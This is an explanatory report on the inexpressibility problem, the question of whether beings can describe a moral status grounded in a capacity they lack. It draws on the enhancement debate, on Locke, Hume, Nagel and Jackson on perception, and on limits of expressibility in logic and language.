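# The inexpressibility problem: describing a moral status without the capacity that constitutes it

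## Moral status, capacities and what counts as describing them

The inexpressibility problem is the difficulty of describing a moral status higher than one's own. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, named it during a debate about whether human enhancement, through biotechnology or cybernetic implants, could one day produce beings who matter more morally than people do.

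A sheep can tell the farmer from the dog and remember which of them brings hay. On a common view in ethics, the farmer has a stronger claim to protection than the sheep because the farmer is a person and the sheep is not. The sheep cannot say what makes this difference, and its lack of speech is only part of the reason. If it suddenly acquired a few hundred words for grass, weather, fear and other sheep, it would still have none for making a promise, blaming someone for breaking it, or judging whether the excuse was good enough.

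Human beings might stand in the same relation to some other being, one whose status rests on a capacity that people lack as completely as sheep lack this one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises the same possibility in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. He writes that a sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and that some future entity might likewise have an "unknown property Z" that people can neither possess nor imagine and that gives it a higher moral status than theirs. He concedes that he can present the idea only in the abstract.

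### Standing and status

Allen Buchanan opened the systematic discussion of these questions with *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), and his definitions are still used. Agar quotes and adopts them in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (online 2012, print 2013). A being has moral standing if it "counts morally, in its own right", and it either has this standing or does not. Hurting a sheep is wrong for the sheep's sake, whereas throwing a rock can be wrong only for other reasons, such as that somebody owns it or that it may break a window.

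Moral status is comparative, so one being with moral standing may count for more than another. Most people think that a person counts for more than a sheep. In Agar's example, it would be a mistake to save a rock from a burning building instead of a cat, or a cat instead of a person.

Other writers use "moral standing" and "moral status" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats them as synonyms, and Schwitzgebel writes "standing" where Buchanan would write "status". Even Agar departs a little from the definitions he borrows. He gives rocks a moral status of zero and says that only things like the concept of roundness, which nobody would know how to sacrifice, have no moral status at all. In Buchanan's terms, a rock has no moral standing, so the question of its status doesn't arise.

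Whether a being "counts for more" is a matter of how others have reason to treat it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "full moral status", which is usually credited to adult humans, as centrally a very strong presumption against interference. Others may not kill such a being, experiment on it or directly make it suffer, except in a narrow range of circumstances. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and to treat it fairly. A lower status could then consist of weaker reasons of the same kinds, or of fewer kinds. For instance, there might be a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it.

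On this usage, full status is the highest moral status, but participants in the debate about enhancement question whether any status could be higher. They call a hypothetical being with a status higher than personhood a "post-person", or sometimes a "supra-person". Buchanan calls a person who meets no criterion for a higher status a "mere person".

A stronger reason to save one being than another does not by itself show that their moral status differs. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is far worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that difference in harm alone could explain why a rescuer should choose a human over a rabbit, even if the two had equal status. Moral goodness is also distinct from moral status. Agar distinguishes enhancements of moral disposition, which would make people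 act better, for example by boosting empathy, from enhancements of moral status, which would increase a being's entitlement to benefits and make it less eligible for harm. Describing a being with a richer life or a better character is therefore not enough to describe one with a higher status.

### Capacities that constitute a status

Many theories base a being's moral status on something it can do. In such a theory, a capacity constitutes a status when having the capacity is what gives a being that status. This is a stronger relation than evidence. Wearing shoes is excellent evidence of being a person, but taking them off doesn't lower a person's moral status. The criterion for a status is the condition a being must meet to have it, so when a capacity constitutes a status, the criterion is having that capacity.

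The relation is clearer when only the animal's capacity changes. Agar imagines cybernetic modifications that give a sheep mental powers identical to those of human persons. The sheep still has wool and four legs, but on these theories it now qualifies for the protections due to persons. In *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, the editorial that accompanied Agar's paper, Powell runs the same thought experiment with a dog and reports that virtually all parties to the debate accept the result. They disagree about whether a similar enhancement could give a person a higher moral status, which Buchanan doubts.

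The debate centres on a Kantian criterion of personhood. Kant held that autonomy, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning, gives rational beings their dignity. Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do rather than about what is the case. In the version that Buchanan and Agar discuss, a person is a being capable of practical reason who can hold others accountable and be held accountable by them. For example, a farmer who lets a fence rot can recognise a neighbour's complaint as a complaint, offer a justification, and accept or reject the neighbour's reply.

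The main alternative descends from John Locke. *Rethinking personhood and agency* summarises him as linking personhood to consciousness, particularly self-reflection and memory. Locke used this link to explain what makes someone the same person over time, and later philosophers turned it into a criterion of moral status. Michael Tooley's criterion, for example, was awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of mental states. According to Agar, the Lockean view is that persons are rational, self-conscious beings who are aware of having interests that persist over time.

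Whether a creature counts as a person can depend on which of these criteria is used. A creature that remembered last winter, dreaded the next one and understood itself as the same individual in both would come close to meeting the Lockean criterion, but it would fail the Kantian one if it could never ask whether it ought to do something. Agar notes that turning a sheep into a Kantian person might therefore require different modifications from turning it into a Lockean one. He argues mostly in Kantian terms but means his conclusions to hold for any account on which a cognitive capacity is essential to personhood.

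Either criterion can work as a threshold, a level of a capacity at which moral status changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the capacity to value things. If that capacity is enough for a high status, a being that can recognise only one value, and only rarely, has the same status as a being that constantly recognises many. Thresholds explain why a shrewd adult and a muddled one have equal status. On the rival, scalar conception, status rises continuously with the capacity, so the shrewd adult's life would seem to deserve more protection than the muddled one's, which few people accept. The threshold view is awkward too, because two beings just either side of the line may differ very little yet have very different claims.

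All of this assumes that moral status depends on sophisticated capacities, and the standard objection to such theories is that they leave some people out. Infants cannot reason practically or think of themselves as lasting through time, and some people with severe cognitive impairments never will. Yet most people believe that both groups have full moral status. Philosophers have tried to repair the theories by appealing to potential capacities, or have grounded status in something else, such as species membership or relationships. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no existing account fully succeeds in giving infants and impaired humans full status while withholding it from most animals. The inexpressibility problem arises for theories in which the criterion for status is itself a way of thinking. Someone who thinks that belonging to the human species confers full status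 has no reason to expect trouble describing that criterion, because understanding it doesn't require a capacity that only humans have.

### Four things "describing a status" can mean

People who complain that nobody can describe a higher moral status may have several different failures in mind. The classification below is this report's own; neither Agar nor Buchanan sets it out in this form.

- Naming the status. "Post-person" is a name for any being that ranks above persons, and anyone who understands "above" can use the word without knowing what would earn a being the title.
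- Giving a functional description of the capacity: what it does, what it responds to, and how beings that have it behave differently from beings that do not. An observer can often supply this without exercising the capacity.
- Explaining why the capacity should raise status. In a short reply to the philosopher David DeGrazia, *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* (2012), Agar calls an account "constructive" if it attempts this, by making clear why the beings it depicts have a superior entitlement to benefits and are less eligible for harms.
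- Having a first-hand grasp of the capacity, meaning the understanding that comes from being able to exercise it. Strictly speaking this is not a description at all. It belongs here because a speaker who lacks it may repeat a correct description and still not understand it properly.

A being can manage some of these and fail at others. Suppose the engineers who modify the sheep give it language, a long memory and a talent for spotting patterns in behaviour, but no ability to treat anything as a reason for or against what it does. (Such a mind may not be possible.) The sheep learns the word "person" and applies it correctly to the farmer and the vet. It also observes that when one person damages another's fence, the two exchange sounds, and that some sounds end the quarrel while others make it worse. It may become very good at predicting which sounds will end it. So it has a name for personhood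 and a fair functional description of mutual accountability.

This sheep cannot explain why creatures that behave this way should have a stronger claim to life than it has, or why being able to admit fault should matter morally. As far as it can tell, an apology is a way to end a fight, like a clash of horns. It has no first-hand grasp of what the farmer is doing when he accepts that he was in the wrong.

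Ordinary adults, by contrast, give and demand reasons every day, so they have a secure first-hand grasp of the Kantian capacity. But few of them could explain why it should make killing them worse than killing a sheep. Philosophers who have tried disagree, and they have proposed competing criteria of personhood. Anyone who demands an explanation of why some further capacity would raise status is therefore asking for something people find hard to supply even in their own case. Much of the later dispute is about a harder question, whether anyone could have the explanation without the first-hand grasp.

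### Removable and permanent limits

Failures of description also differ in how long they last, and some can be removed by learning, new vocabulary or a new capacity. Someone who cannot say what a prime number is can be taught. A community with no word for a certain kind of debt can borrow or coin one. An infant cannot say what a promise is, and no lesson or word would help yet, but in a few years the child will have developed the capacity that the explanation requires.

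The sheep's limit looks different, because a mind of that kind could never overcome it through schooling or growing up. Colin McGinn holds that human minds have such limits too. He uses the term "cognitive closure" for cases where a mind's ways of forming concepts can never reach some property of the world. His examples include free will and the relation of mind to body. Vlerick and Boudry, in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), dispute his case for limits that hold in principle.

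A limit is "permanent" here if it lasts for as long as the mind remains the same kind of mind. The fully modified sheep can describe personhood, but it no longer has a sheep's mind. Someone who says that human beings cannot describe a certain status may therefore mean that no change would enable them to, or only that they would have to become a different kind of thinker. Their present inability does not settle which is true, or whether the limit is permanent at all, since the infant and the sheep are equally unable to explain a promise today, though the infant will normally learn to.

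Agar argues that when a cognitive capacity constitutes a moral status, beings who lack the capacity cannot adequately describe the criterion for that status. On this view, the failure of mere persons to describe a status above personhood does not settle whether such a status exists.

The word "adequately" leaves room for interpretation. Agar writes about post-persons at length, so naming them is plainly not the difficulty. He also allows that people can imagine much of what cognitively enhanced beings might do, such as absorbing all twenty volumes of the *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes. But he denies that people can understand why any such power would raise a being's status, and he ties that understanding closely to first-hand grasp. Agar (2013) writes in *Still afraid of needy post-persons* that mice who truly understood why persons rank above them would be capable of practical reason,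 and so would be persons. In that sense, the limit he describes is permanent for mere persons, though an individual might escape it by becoming a post-person.

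## 1690 to 1990: describing a sense one does not have

Agar's claim about moral status is related to an older question in the philosophy of perception. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have asked whether someone who lacks a sense can learn from words what that sense reveals. Most thought words could not fully convey this, but they disagreed about what words leave out.

### Scarlet and the missing shade of blue

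In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke tells of a studious blind man who had long puzzled over the names of colours and consulted his books and friends about them. One day he boasted that he now knew what "scarlet" meant. When a friend asked him what it was, he answered that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

Locke thought no other verbal answer would have served the blind man better. He held that to define a word is to convey its meaning with several other words that are not synonyms for it. This works when the idea behind the word has parts, because each of the other words can supply one of them. But some ideas, such as the look of scarlet or the taste of pineapple, are "simple", meaning they have no parts. Locke concluded that no string of words can produce a simple idea in someone who has never had it, and that people can get one only through the appropriate sense.

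Knowing what causes a sensation doesn't give someone the idea of it either. Some of Locke's contemporaries held that light consists of tiny globules striking the eye. Even if they were right, Locke replied, a blind man could understand the theory perfectly and still have no idea of light, just as knowing the shape and motion of a blade gives nobody the idea of the pain it causes. Comparisons help a little more, since someone who hears that pineapple tastes partly like fruits he already knows gets closer to the taste, but only to the extent that the flavors are alike.

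Locke thought a blind man could learn from words what a statue is, because touch has already given him the idea of shape, but not what a picture is, because he has no idea of colour. He illustrates this with a sculptor and a painter who asked a blind man to judge which of their arts was superior. The blind man ran his hands over the statue and admired it. Then he felt the flat canvas while the two artists told him he was touching a forehead, an eye, a nose. He declared the painting must be a divine work, since it could show them all these parts where he felt nothing.

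Hume turned this into a general theory of thought in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He held that every idea is a copy of an earlier "impression", his word for a sensation, emotion or other lively experience. The mind can combine, rearrange, enlarge or shrink these copies, so people can imagine a golden mountain without having seen one, but it cannot invent the materials it combines. His evidence was that a blind man has no notion of colours and a deaf man none of sounds, and that either would acquire the ideas if he gained the missing sense.

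In the same passage, Hume extended the point from the senses to character. He wrote that a mild man can form no idea of lasting revenge or cruelty, and that a selfish person cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship and generosity. He thought the effect was weaker here, because hardly anyone entirely lacks a passion common to the species. He also accepted that "other beings may possess many senses of which we can have no conception", so he did not treat our failure to conceive of a sense as a reason to think that no being has it.

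This is hard to reconcile with a test that Hume proposed a page later. He advised that when we suspect a philosophical term has no meaning, we should ask which impression its idea comes from. If there is none, the suspicion is confirmed. A word for the particular quality that an alien sense reveals would fail this test for human beings, but the phrase "a sense that people lack" would pass, because people know what senses are and what it is to lack one. The name "post-person" passes in the same way.

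Hume admitted one exception to his theory. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue but one. Someone lays all the other shades in front of him, from the deepest to the lightest, and he notices that two neighbours are further apart than the rest. Hume thought most people would say that the man could imagine the missing shade without ever having seen it, but he found the case so unusual that he left his general rule as it was. Nelson (1989) discusses an attempt by the philosopher Cummins to remove the exception. If having an idea of a shade only means being able to recognise it, a man who knows all its neighbours may well have the idea before he has seen the shade.

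The man succeeds because he has an ordered range of colours and can see where the gap falls in it, whereas a man born blind has no such range. Higher capacities could present either situation. A memory ten times better than any human memory lies further along a scale that people know, so they can imagine it much as Hume thought they formed the idea of God, by taking the wisdom and goodness they find in themselves and increasing them without limit. A capacity unrelated to any human one would be more like a new sense. Even when people can imagine more of a capacity, that does not explain why having more of it should raise a being's moral status.

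### Bats and the reach of human concepts

Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* moved the discussion from human blindness to other species. Nagel argued mainly against attempts to reduce the mind to the physical brain, and he used the bat to show what they leave out. He proposed that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself.

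Nagel chose bats because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, and because most of them perceive the world through sonar. They emit high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture. Humans have no such sense, and Nagel saw no reason to think that sonar feels like anything they can imagine. People imagine unfamiliar experiences by modifying their own, and sonar is too different from human experience for this to work. He concluded that they cannot conceive of its specific character. A man who imagines having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic learns at most what it would be like for him to behave like a bat.

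People can still form what Nagel called a schematic conception of a bat's experience, in which bats presumably feel some versions of pain, fear and hunger, and sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception. In a later reply to Ristau, who had surveyed scientific findings about the experiences of bats and other animals, Nagel complained that she had seriously misrepresented him as holding that nothing can be known about what it is like to be a bat.

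The limit also comes in degrees. Nagel's "point of view" belongs to a type of creature, not a single individual, so one person can often know what another's experience is like, though this becomes less likely the more the two differ. He acknowledged in a note that even the gap between humans and bats might be narrower than he supposed. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and anyone who knew what that was like might be able to extrapolate a little towards the experience of a bat's sonar. Hume's man does the same with shades of blue, but the difference he has to bridge is much smaller.

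Nagel answered doubts that there could be facts nobody can conceive by asking readers to imagine intelligent bats or Martians trying to work out what it is like to be human. The structure of their minds might make this impossible. If they concluded that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, they would be wrong, as humans know. People would make the same mistake if they drew this conclusion about bats.

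The reversal shows that a failure to conceive of something can be poor evidence against it, but it gives no positive evidence for anything in particular. Nagel had other grounds for believing that bats have experience, such as the fact that they are mammals. There are no known post-persons to observe, so anyone arguing that a higher status is likely, and not just possible, needs other evidence.

Reflecting on bats also led Nagel to a more general conclusion, that there are facts no human language can express. Some facts lie beyond only the concepts people happen to have. The transfinite numbers, which the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had wiped out humanity before anyone discovered them. People can overcome that kind of limit by developing new concepts, as Cantor did. Other facts might stay beyond human reach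 even if the species lasted forever, because human minds cannot use the concepts they require. Nagel thought people could have reason to accept that such facts exist without being able to state them.

At the end of the essay, Nagel nevertheless proposed an "objective phenomenology" to push back this limit. It would describe the character of experiences, at least in part, in terms that beings incapable of having them could understand. He suggested starting with concepts that would explain to someone blind from birth what it is like to see. He thought comparisons such as the one between red and the sound of a trumpet were of little use, and hoped to describe the structure of perception instead. A blind person can learn, for example, that orange lies between red and yellow and that nothing looks reddish green. Nagel expected the project to reach a limit eventually, but thought it could express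 much more than existing language does. Psychologists have since used experiments to study how much of this structure blind people learn from conversation.

### Fred's extra colour and Mary's first tomato

Nagel's bat example leaves open the possibility that people simply know too little about bats. Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) rules this out by stipulating complete physical knowledge. Jackson wanted to refute physicalism, the view that the world is entirely physical, so that a complete physical account of it would omit nothing. He argued that such an account would omit "qualia", the felt qualities of experiences, such as the itchiness of an itch or the smell of a rose.

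Jackson's first example was a man called Fred who sees one more colour than anybody else. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups, and he makes the same groups again after someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded. He explains that what other people call red is two colours to him, as different from each other as yellow is from blue, which he calls "red1" and "red2". Scientists who examine him find that his visual system separates two bands of wavelengths that have the same effect on everyone else. Jackson argued that these scientists could learn every physical fact about Fred's eyes, brain and behaviour and still not know what his extra colour looks like.

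Fred is closer to a post-person than the better-known Mary, because his capacity exceeds the normal human range. Other people can name his extra colour, establish that he can see it, and give a good functional description of what he does with it. Jackson compared anyone who denied that Fred sees an extra colour to the inhabitants of H. G. Wells's story "The Country of the Blind", who ridicule a visitor's sight even though it lets him avoid ditches and win fights.

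Mary makes the same point with ordinary colours. She is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world through a black-and-white television. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* notes, her story takes place in a future in which science has discovered all the physical facts. Mary learns every one of them, including everything that colour vision does in the brain and in behaviour. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. In *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Jackson set out the argument in three steps:

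1. Before she leaves, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Before she leaves, her knowledge of other people is incomplete, because she finds out something new about them when she gets out.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that the physical account leaves out.

He added that the argument doesn't depend on whether Mary could have imagined red, since she might have imagined it correctly by luck and still not have known. He also found it very hard to believe that she could fill the gap by deducing more from what she already knew. And she learns something about other people, whose experiences had all along had a conspicuous feature of which she was quite unaware.

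Jackson thought Mary could learn something about colours from words while she is in the room. She could learn from lectures on black-and-white television that the quality people associate with yellow differs from the one they associate with blue nearly as much as white differs from black. Nagel hoped to collect this structural information, but Jackson thought it would leave Mary ignorant of the colours themselves.

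Jackson ended his 1982 paper by defending the idea that some things are beyond human understanding. He imagined intelligent sea slugs at the bottom of the deepest ocean. Their sciences work well within their restricted world, and their tough-minded philosophers insist that the terms of those sciences can in principle describe everything. He suggested that there might also be "super beings" who stand to humans as humans stand to the slugs. He argued that evolution fitted human minds for survival, and that it would be surprising if everything in the universe were relevant to survival.

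### What did Mary lack?

Nearly everyone agrees that something happens to Mary when she sees the tomato. Physicalists deny that she learns a non-physical fact, and they have given several accounts of what happens instead. These accounts matter here because Mary is an ideal outside observer, so even a perfect functional description of a capacity would leave out whatever she lacks before she sees the tomato.

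Laurence Nemirow, in a 1980 review of a book by Nagel, and David Lewis, in later work, replied that she gains abilities. Lewis stated the opposing case in a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, using the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know what it tastes like, and according to Lewis's opponent no amount of science will help, so tasting it must supply a special kind of information. Lewis rejected this conclusion. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles but never ridden one lacks a skill, even if the books left out no facts about bicycles. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that most commentators read more into this view than Lewis intended, because Lewis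 used "information" in a special sense.

Jackson answered with another episode from Mary's life. In it, she has heard a lecture on whether anyone can know what goes on in other minds. After seeing her first tomato, she decides that she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities don't change while she hesitates, so she must be hesitating about something else. Jackson suggested that it was a fact about other people, but admitted that his argument was not a proof.

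*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* raises a different objection. It argues that people need to know what an experience is like before they can acquire the relevant abilities, so the abilities don't settle whether this earlier knowledge is knowledge of a fact. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* considers another objection, that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of factual knowledge. If so, Lewis's contrast between skills and facts fails.

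If Lewis was right, people could in principle state every fact about a capacity they lack. A sheep that had language and observed people well might give a complete account of human accountability while being unable to hold anybody to account. If some fact about accountability explained why persons have a higher status, the sheep could state that too. A sceptic about post-persons could then reasonably ask for a description of the higher status, and "you would have to be one to know" would not be an adequate reason for withholding it. The limit could also be removed, at least for experiences. In the Vegemite case, artificial means might give someone counterfeit traces of the taste, and that person would have the ability without ever having tasted Vegemite.

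In "Phenomenal States" (1990), Brian Loar granted that Mary gains more than a skill, and he argued that she gains a new concept of a property she already knew about. A child can similarly know water well and learn about H2O without realising that they are the same. Loar thought that people who have seen red acquire a "phenomenal concept" of the experience, which they apply by recognising it. Mary had only a scientific concept of the same physical property. In his view, she could not derive one concept from the other because they work differently in thought. Her new thought is new to her in the way that "this is H2O" is new to the child.

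Nagel wrote that a Martian scientist without eyesight could understand a rainbow as a physical phenomenon but could never understand the human concept of a rainbow. He thought that experience itself resists this kind of explanation, because the point of view is part of what has to be explained. Loar later treated experiences, in effect, as Nagel had treated the rainbow, as physical phenomena that someone could understand without having the human concepts of them.

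On Loar's view, an outsider's description of a capacity can identify the right property and omit nothing that exists, even though the outsider cannot have certain thoughts about that property. Whether this matters for moral status depends on whether the explanation needs those thoughts. The sheep that knows apologies only as a way to end fights may be right about them and still miss a reason the farmer finds in the same event for ranking persons above sheep. This would give Agar much of what he needs without positing extra properties.

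Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he imagined her captors trying to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. Mary isn't fooled, because she already knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system and what reactions they would produce in her, so she can tell at once which colour she is seeing. Dennett argued that readers think otherwise because they imagine a woman who knows a great deal about colour vision, when they were told to imagine one who knows everything about it. The encyclopaedia entry *Knowledge Argument* replies that nobody needs to go through every fact Mary knows, because people understand what sort of facts physical facts are well enough to judge whether they could leave something out.

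Jackson eventually gave up the argument. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he wrote that enough information about the physical nature of the actual world would let someone deduce the redness of red, even though it seems otherwise. He and Dennett therefore agree that a complete physical account would not leave Mary ignorant, though most philosophers who reject the argument prefer to say she gains something.

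If Dennett is right, every experience can in principle be described from outside, and anyone who fails to describe one just lacks information. In practice, nobody has Mary's knowledge of even one human brain, and nobody has a post-person's brain to study. So even on Dennett's view, people's inability to describe a higher status today would be little evidence against its existence.

### From seeing to reasoning

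All of these arguments concern what an experience is like, so they would apply directly to a theory that based a being's status on feelings people cannot have. But most theories in the moral-status debate base status on reasoning, and a capacity to weigh reasons or hold someone to account doesn't obviously have a special feel the way seeing scarlet does. Even if it has one, few people think this feel makes killing a person worse than killing a sheep.

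This difference weakens the analogy in one respect. Mary can explain why colour vision is useful, probably better than anyone who has it. She knows how it helps a monkey find ripe fruit among leaves. So a speaker who lacks first-hand grasp of a capacity can still explain why it matters, at least when it matters as a means to something the speaker already understands. Jackson's story suggests that other kinds of importance might escape her. He remarks that Mary had always been mystified that her friends thought her so deprived, and that she understands them only after she has seen colours. The story cannot settle whether moral importance is more like the usefulness of colour vision or more like what Mary was missing.

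The analogy understates the difficulty in another respect. Mary lacks only a sensory input. Her intelligence is intact, so she can follow any explanation. A sheep lacks some of the powers it would need to follow one at all. People might be in the same position with respect to a post-person, and could then fail to understand even the functional description. Agar's argument depends on a connection between understanding a form of reasoning and being able to carry it out. Mary's case doesn't establish this connection, because she never has to reason in a way she can't.

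Locke also divided ideas into simple and complex. He counted murder and sacrilege as compounds that the mind assembles for itself, and he observed that lawmakers have often made laws about acts that existed only in their own minds. Anyone who has the parts can learn such an idea from words. A promise may be one such compound, made up of an intention, a future act and another person's expectations. But Locke thought that thinking and willing are simple ideas, which people get by noticing the workings of their own minds. On his principles, a creature that had never willed anything would have no more idea of willing than the blind man had of scarlet.

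A capacity above practical reason might likewise be a new arrangement of powers that people already have. They could then learn to describe it, though the description might be very long. If it instead contains an element that no human mind has ever had, people could learn from a description what the capacity does and how it relates to their own powers, but they could not acquire the idea of that element.

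## 1930s to 2017: whether language and mathematics have limits of this kind

Locke's blind man and Jackson's Mary lacked something that people around them had. A status above personhood might depend on something that no human being has, which raises the question of whether there are truths that no human being could express. Nobody can give an example of such a truth, because stating it would express it. But in the 1930s logicians proved that certain artificial languages cannot express certain things, and people can see both the limits of these languages and what they leave out.

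### A language that cannot express "finite"

Mathematicians usually state their theories in a formal language called first-order logic. Its sentences combine words for properties and relations with "not", "and", "or", "if" and "equals", and with two quantifiers, "for every thing" and "there is a thing". These quantifiers cover individual things but not collections of things or functions from one thing to another. A first-order sentence is true or false in a "structure", meaning a collection of things with certain properties and relations. For example, "every thing has something larger than it" is true in the structure of the whole numbers and false in a structure of three books.

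First-order logic can express "there are at least three things" as "there is a thing x, a thing y and a thing z, and no two of them are equal." The same method gives a sentence Lₙ for "there are at least n things", for any number n.

Now suppose that some first-order sentence F were true in every finite structure and in no infinite one, so that it amounted to "there are only finitely many things". The proof that no such sentence exists uses the compactness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1930. The theorem concerns sets of sentences, including infinite sets. If every finite selection from the set is true in some structure or other, then there is a single structure in which the whole set is true. The proof has four steps:

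1. Put F in a set together with L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on without end.
2. Take any finite selection from this set. It contains only finitely many of the L sentences, so one of them has the highest number, say L₅₀. In a structure of fifty things, every selected L sentence is true, and F is true as well because fifty is finite.
3. By compactness, there is a structure in which the whole set is true.
4. This structure contains at least n things for every n, so it is infinite. But F is true in it, so it is finite. This is a contradiction, so F cannot exist.

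Replacing F with an infinite set of first-order sentences doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the set. Such a set can express "infinite", although no single first-order sentence can, because L₁, L₂, L₃ and the rest are all true together in exactly the infinite structures.

Second-order logic adds quantifiers over functions, and it can define finiteness in one sentence. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Richard Dedekind. Imagine that everyone in a room hands their coat to somebody in the room, possibly themselves, and that nobody receives two coats. If the number of people is finite, everybody ends up with a coat. If the people are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, each can hand a coat to the next person, and person 0 ends up with none. So a collection is finite exactly when every function that never sends two things to the same thing leaves nothing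 out. In symbols:

∀f [∀x∀y (f(x) = f(y) → x = y) → ∀y∃x f(x) = y]

(The proof that every infinite collection allows such an exchange uses a weak form of the axiom of choice.)

The limit therefore applies to first-order logic and disappears in second-order logic. Second-order logic is richer, but it has no compactness theorem and no mechanical system of rules that yields exactly its logical truths. The definition also works only if "every function" covers every function on the collection. Logicians sometimes let the quantifier range over a smaller stock of functions, and then compactness returns and the sentence is true in some infinite structures too.

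In 1933 Alfred Tarski published a similar result about truth. No formula in the language of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences of that language, because such a formula would let someone construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true. A richer language can define truth for the language of arithmetic, but not for itself.

These results don't identify anything that English cannot express. English has the word "finite", and mathematicians used it to prove that first-order logic has no equivalent. It also has the word "true", which applies to English sentences. In *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber points out that a language without its own truth predicate fails to express at least one property, whereas a language that has one gives rise to paradoxes such as "this sentence is not true". English has one, so arguments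 like Tarski's reveal a problem about paradox that every theory of truth has to face. Tarski similarly thought that people could use everyday language to speak about anything they could speak about meaningfully at all, and that this was why it led to contradictions.

The formal cases show that people can have a limit without noticing it. Someone who could think only in first-order sentences could count as high as he liked and never notice that he had no way to say "finite". His failure to express "finite" would not be evidence that the word has no meaning. But mathematicians can move to second-order logic because they already understand functions. A person trying to describe a higher moral status may need a way of thinking that people don't have, and then new notation would not help.

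### Describing what nobody can picture

People can also describe things they cannot imagine. They cannot picture a four-dimensional cube, for example, but they can work out how many corners and edges it has with basic arithmetic.

Each corner of a square with sides one unit long has two coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so the four corners are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Each corner of an ordinary cube has three such coordinates, so the cube has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners, so a four-dimensional cube has 16.

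An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate. Each corner has n coordinates, so n edges meet there. Multiplying the number of corners, 2ⁿ, by n counts every edge twice, once from each end, so the number of edges is n × 2ⁿ ÷ 2, or n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. This gives 12 for an ordinary cube, which anyone can check by counting, and 32 for a four-dimensional cube.

So being unable to imagine something is a poor reason to think it can't be described. Nagel's proposal to describe the structure of experiences to people who have never had them relies on the same idea. However, the cube is an especially favourable case, because its geometry is entirely structural and each step of the derivation extends something familiar from the square. The derivation also requires arithmetic, so it would be useless to a creature that couldn't count. If a post-person's capacity is beyond human reasoning in the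 way that arithmetic is beyond a mind without numbers, people may be unable to follow a description even when they have one.

### Whether all human languages can express the same thoughts

In the 1970s, the philosopher of language Jerrold Katz defended what he called the principle of effability, which holds that every thought can be expressed by some sentence in every natural language. Languages differ in vocabulary, but Katz regarded a missing word as a temporary gap that speakers can fill by coining a word or using a longer phrase.

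Ancient Greek seems to provide a counterexample, because it had no expression for the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi. Hofweber uses this example to state an argument that English has limits too. English can express properties that Ancient Greek could not, and there is no reason to think that languages will stop gaining expressive power. Future languages will therefore probably express properties that English cannot.

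He replies that "expressible" has several senses. Ancient Greek had no phrase that picked out the property of tasting better than Diet Pepsi on every occasion of use. But its speakers could not express the property only because they had no can of Diet Pepsi to point to. With one in front of him, a speaker could have pointed to it and said the equivalent of "tasting better than this".

The property of being a quark, one of the particles that make up protons and neutrons, is a harder case because it seems that an English speaker in 1600 could not have expressed it in any situation. Hofweber sketches two ways physicists might have come to express it. If "quark" gets its meaning from a theory, an earlier speaker could have expressed the property by stating the theory. If it means the kind of thing that causes certain effects on an instrument, an earlier speaker standing in front of the instrument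 could have said "the kind of thing that causes this". He admits these are rough outlines.

Together, the examples led him to hypothesize that all human languages can express the same things, provided their speakers can be in any situation. He excludes traffic signs, programming languages and the dances of bees, and he thinks evidence about actual languages could refute the hypothesis.

On the second account of "quark", someone who met a post-person could talk about its special capacity as whatever enables this being to behave in this way. That phrase would name the capacity and partly describe its function, but it wouldn't explain why the capacity raises the being's status.

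Human languages could also be equally expressive and still share a limit. Hofweber notes that his hypothesis allows for "completely alien" propositions, which nobody could express in any human language or any situation. Katz's principle also allows for them if "thought" means something that human beings can think. If "thought" covers every truth, including truths that only other minds could grasp, translations between Greek and English are not enough to support the principle, because ancient Greeks and modern English speakers have the same kind of mind.

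### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of a completely alien way of thinking. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), which he gave as a lecture in December 1973, he criticised the view that different cultures or scientific traditions see the world through different systems of concepts that cannot be translated into one another. He observed that defenders of this view have no trouble describing the supposedly foreign systems in their own words. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, claimed that the metaphysics of the Hopi language was too alien to match up with English, and then used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

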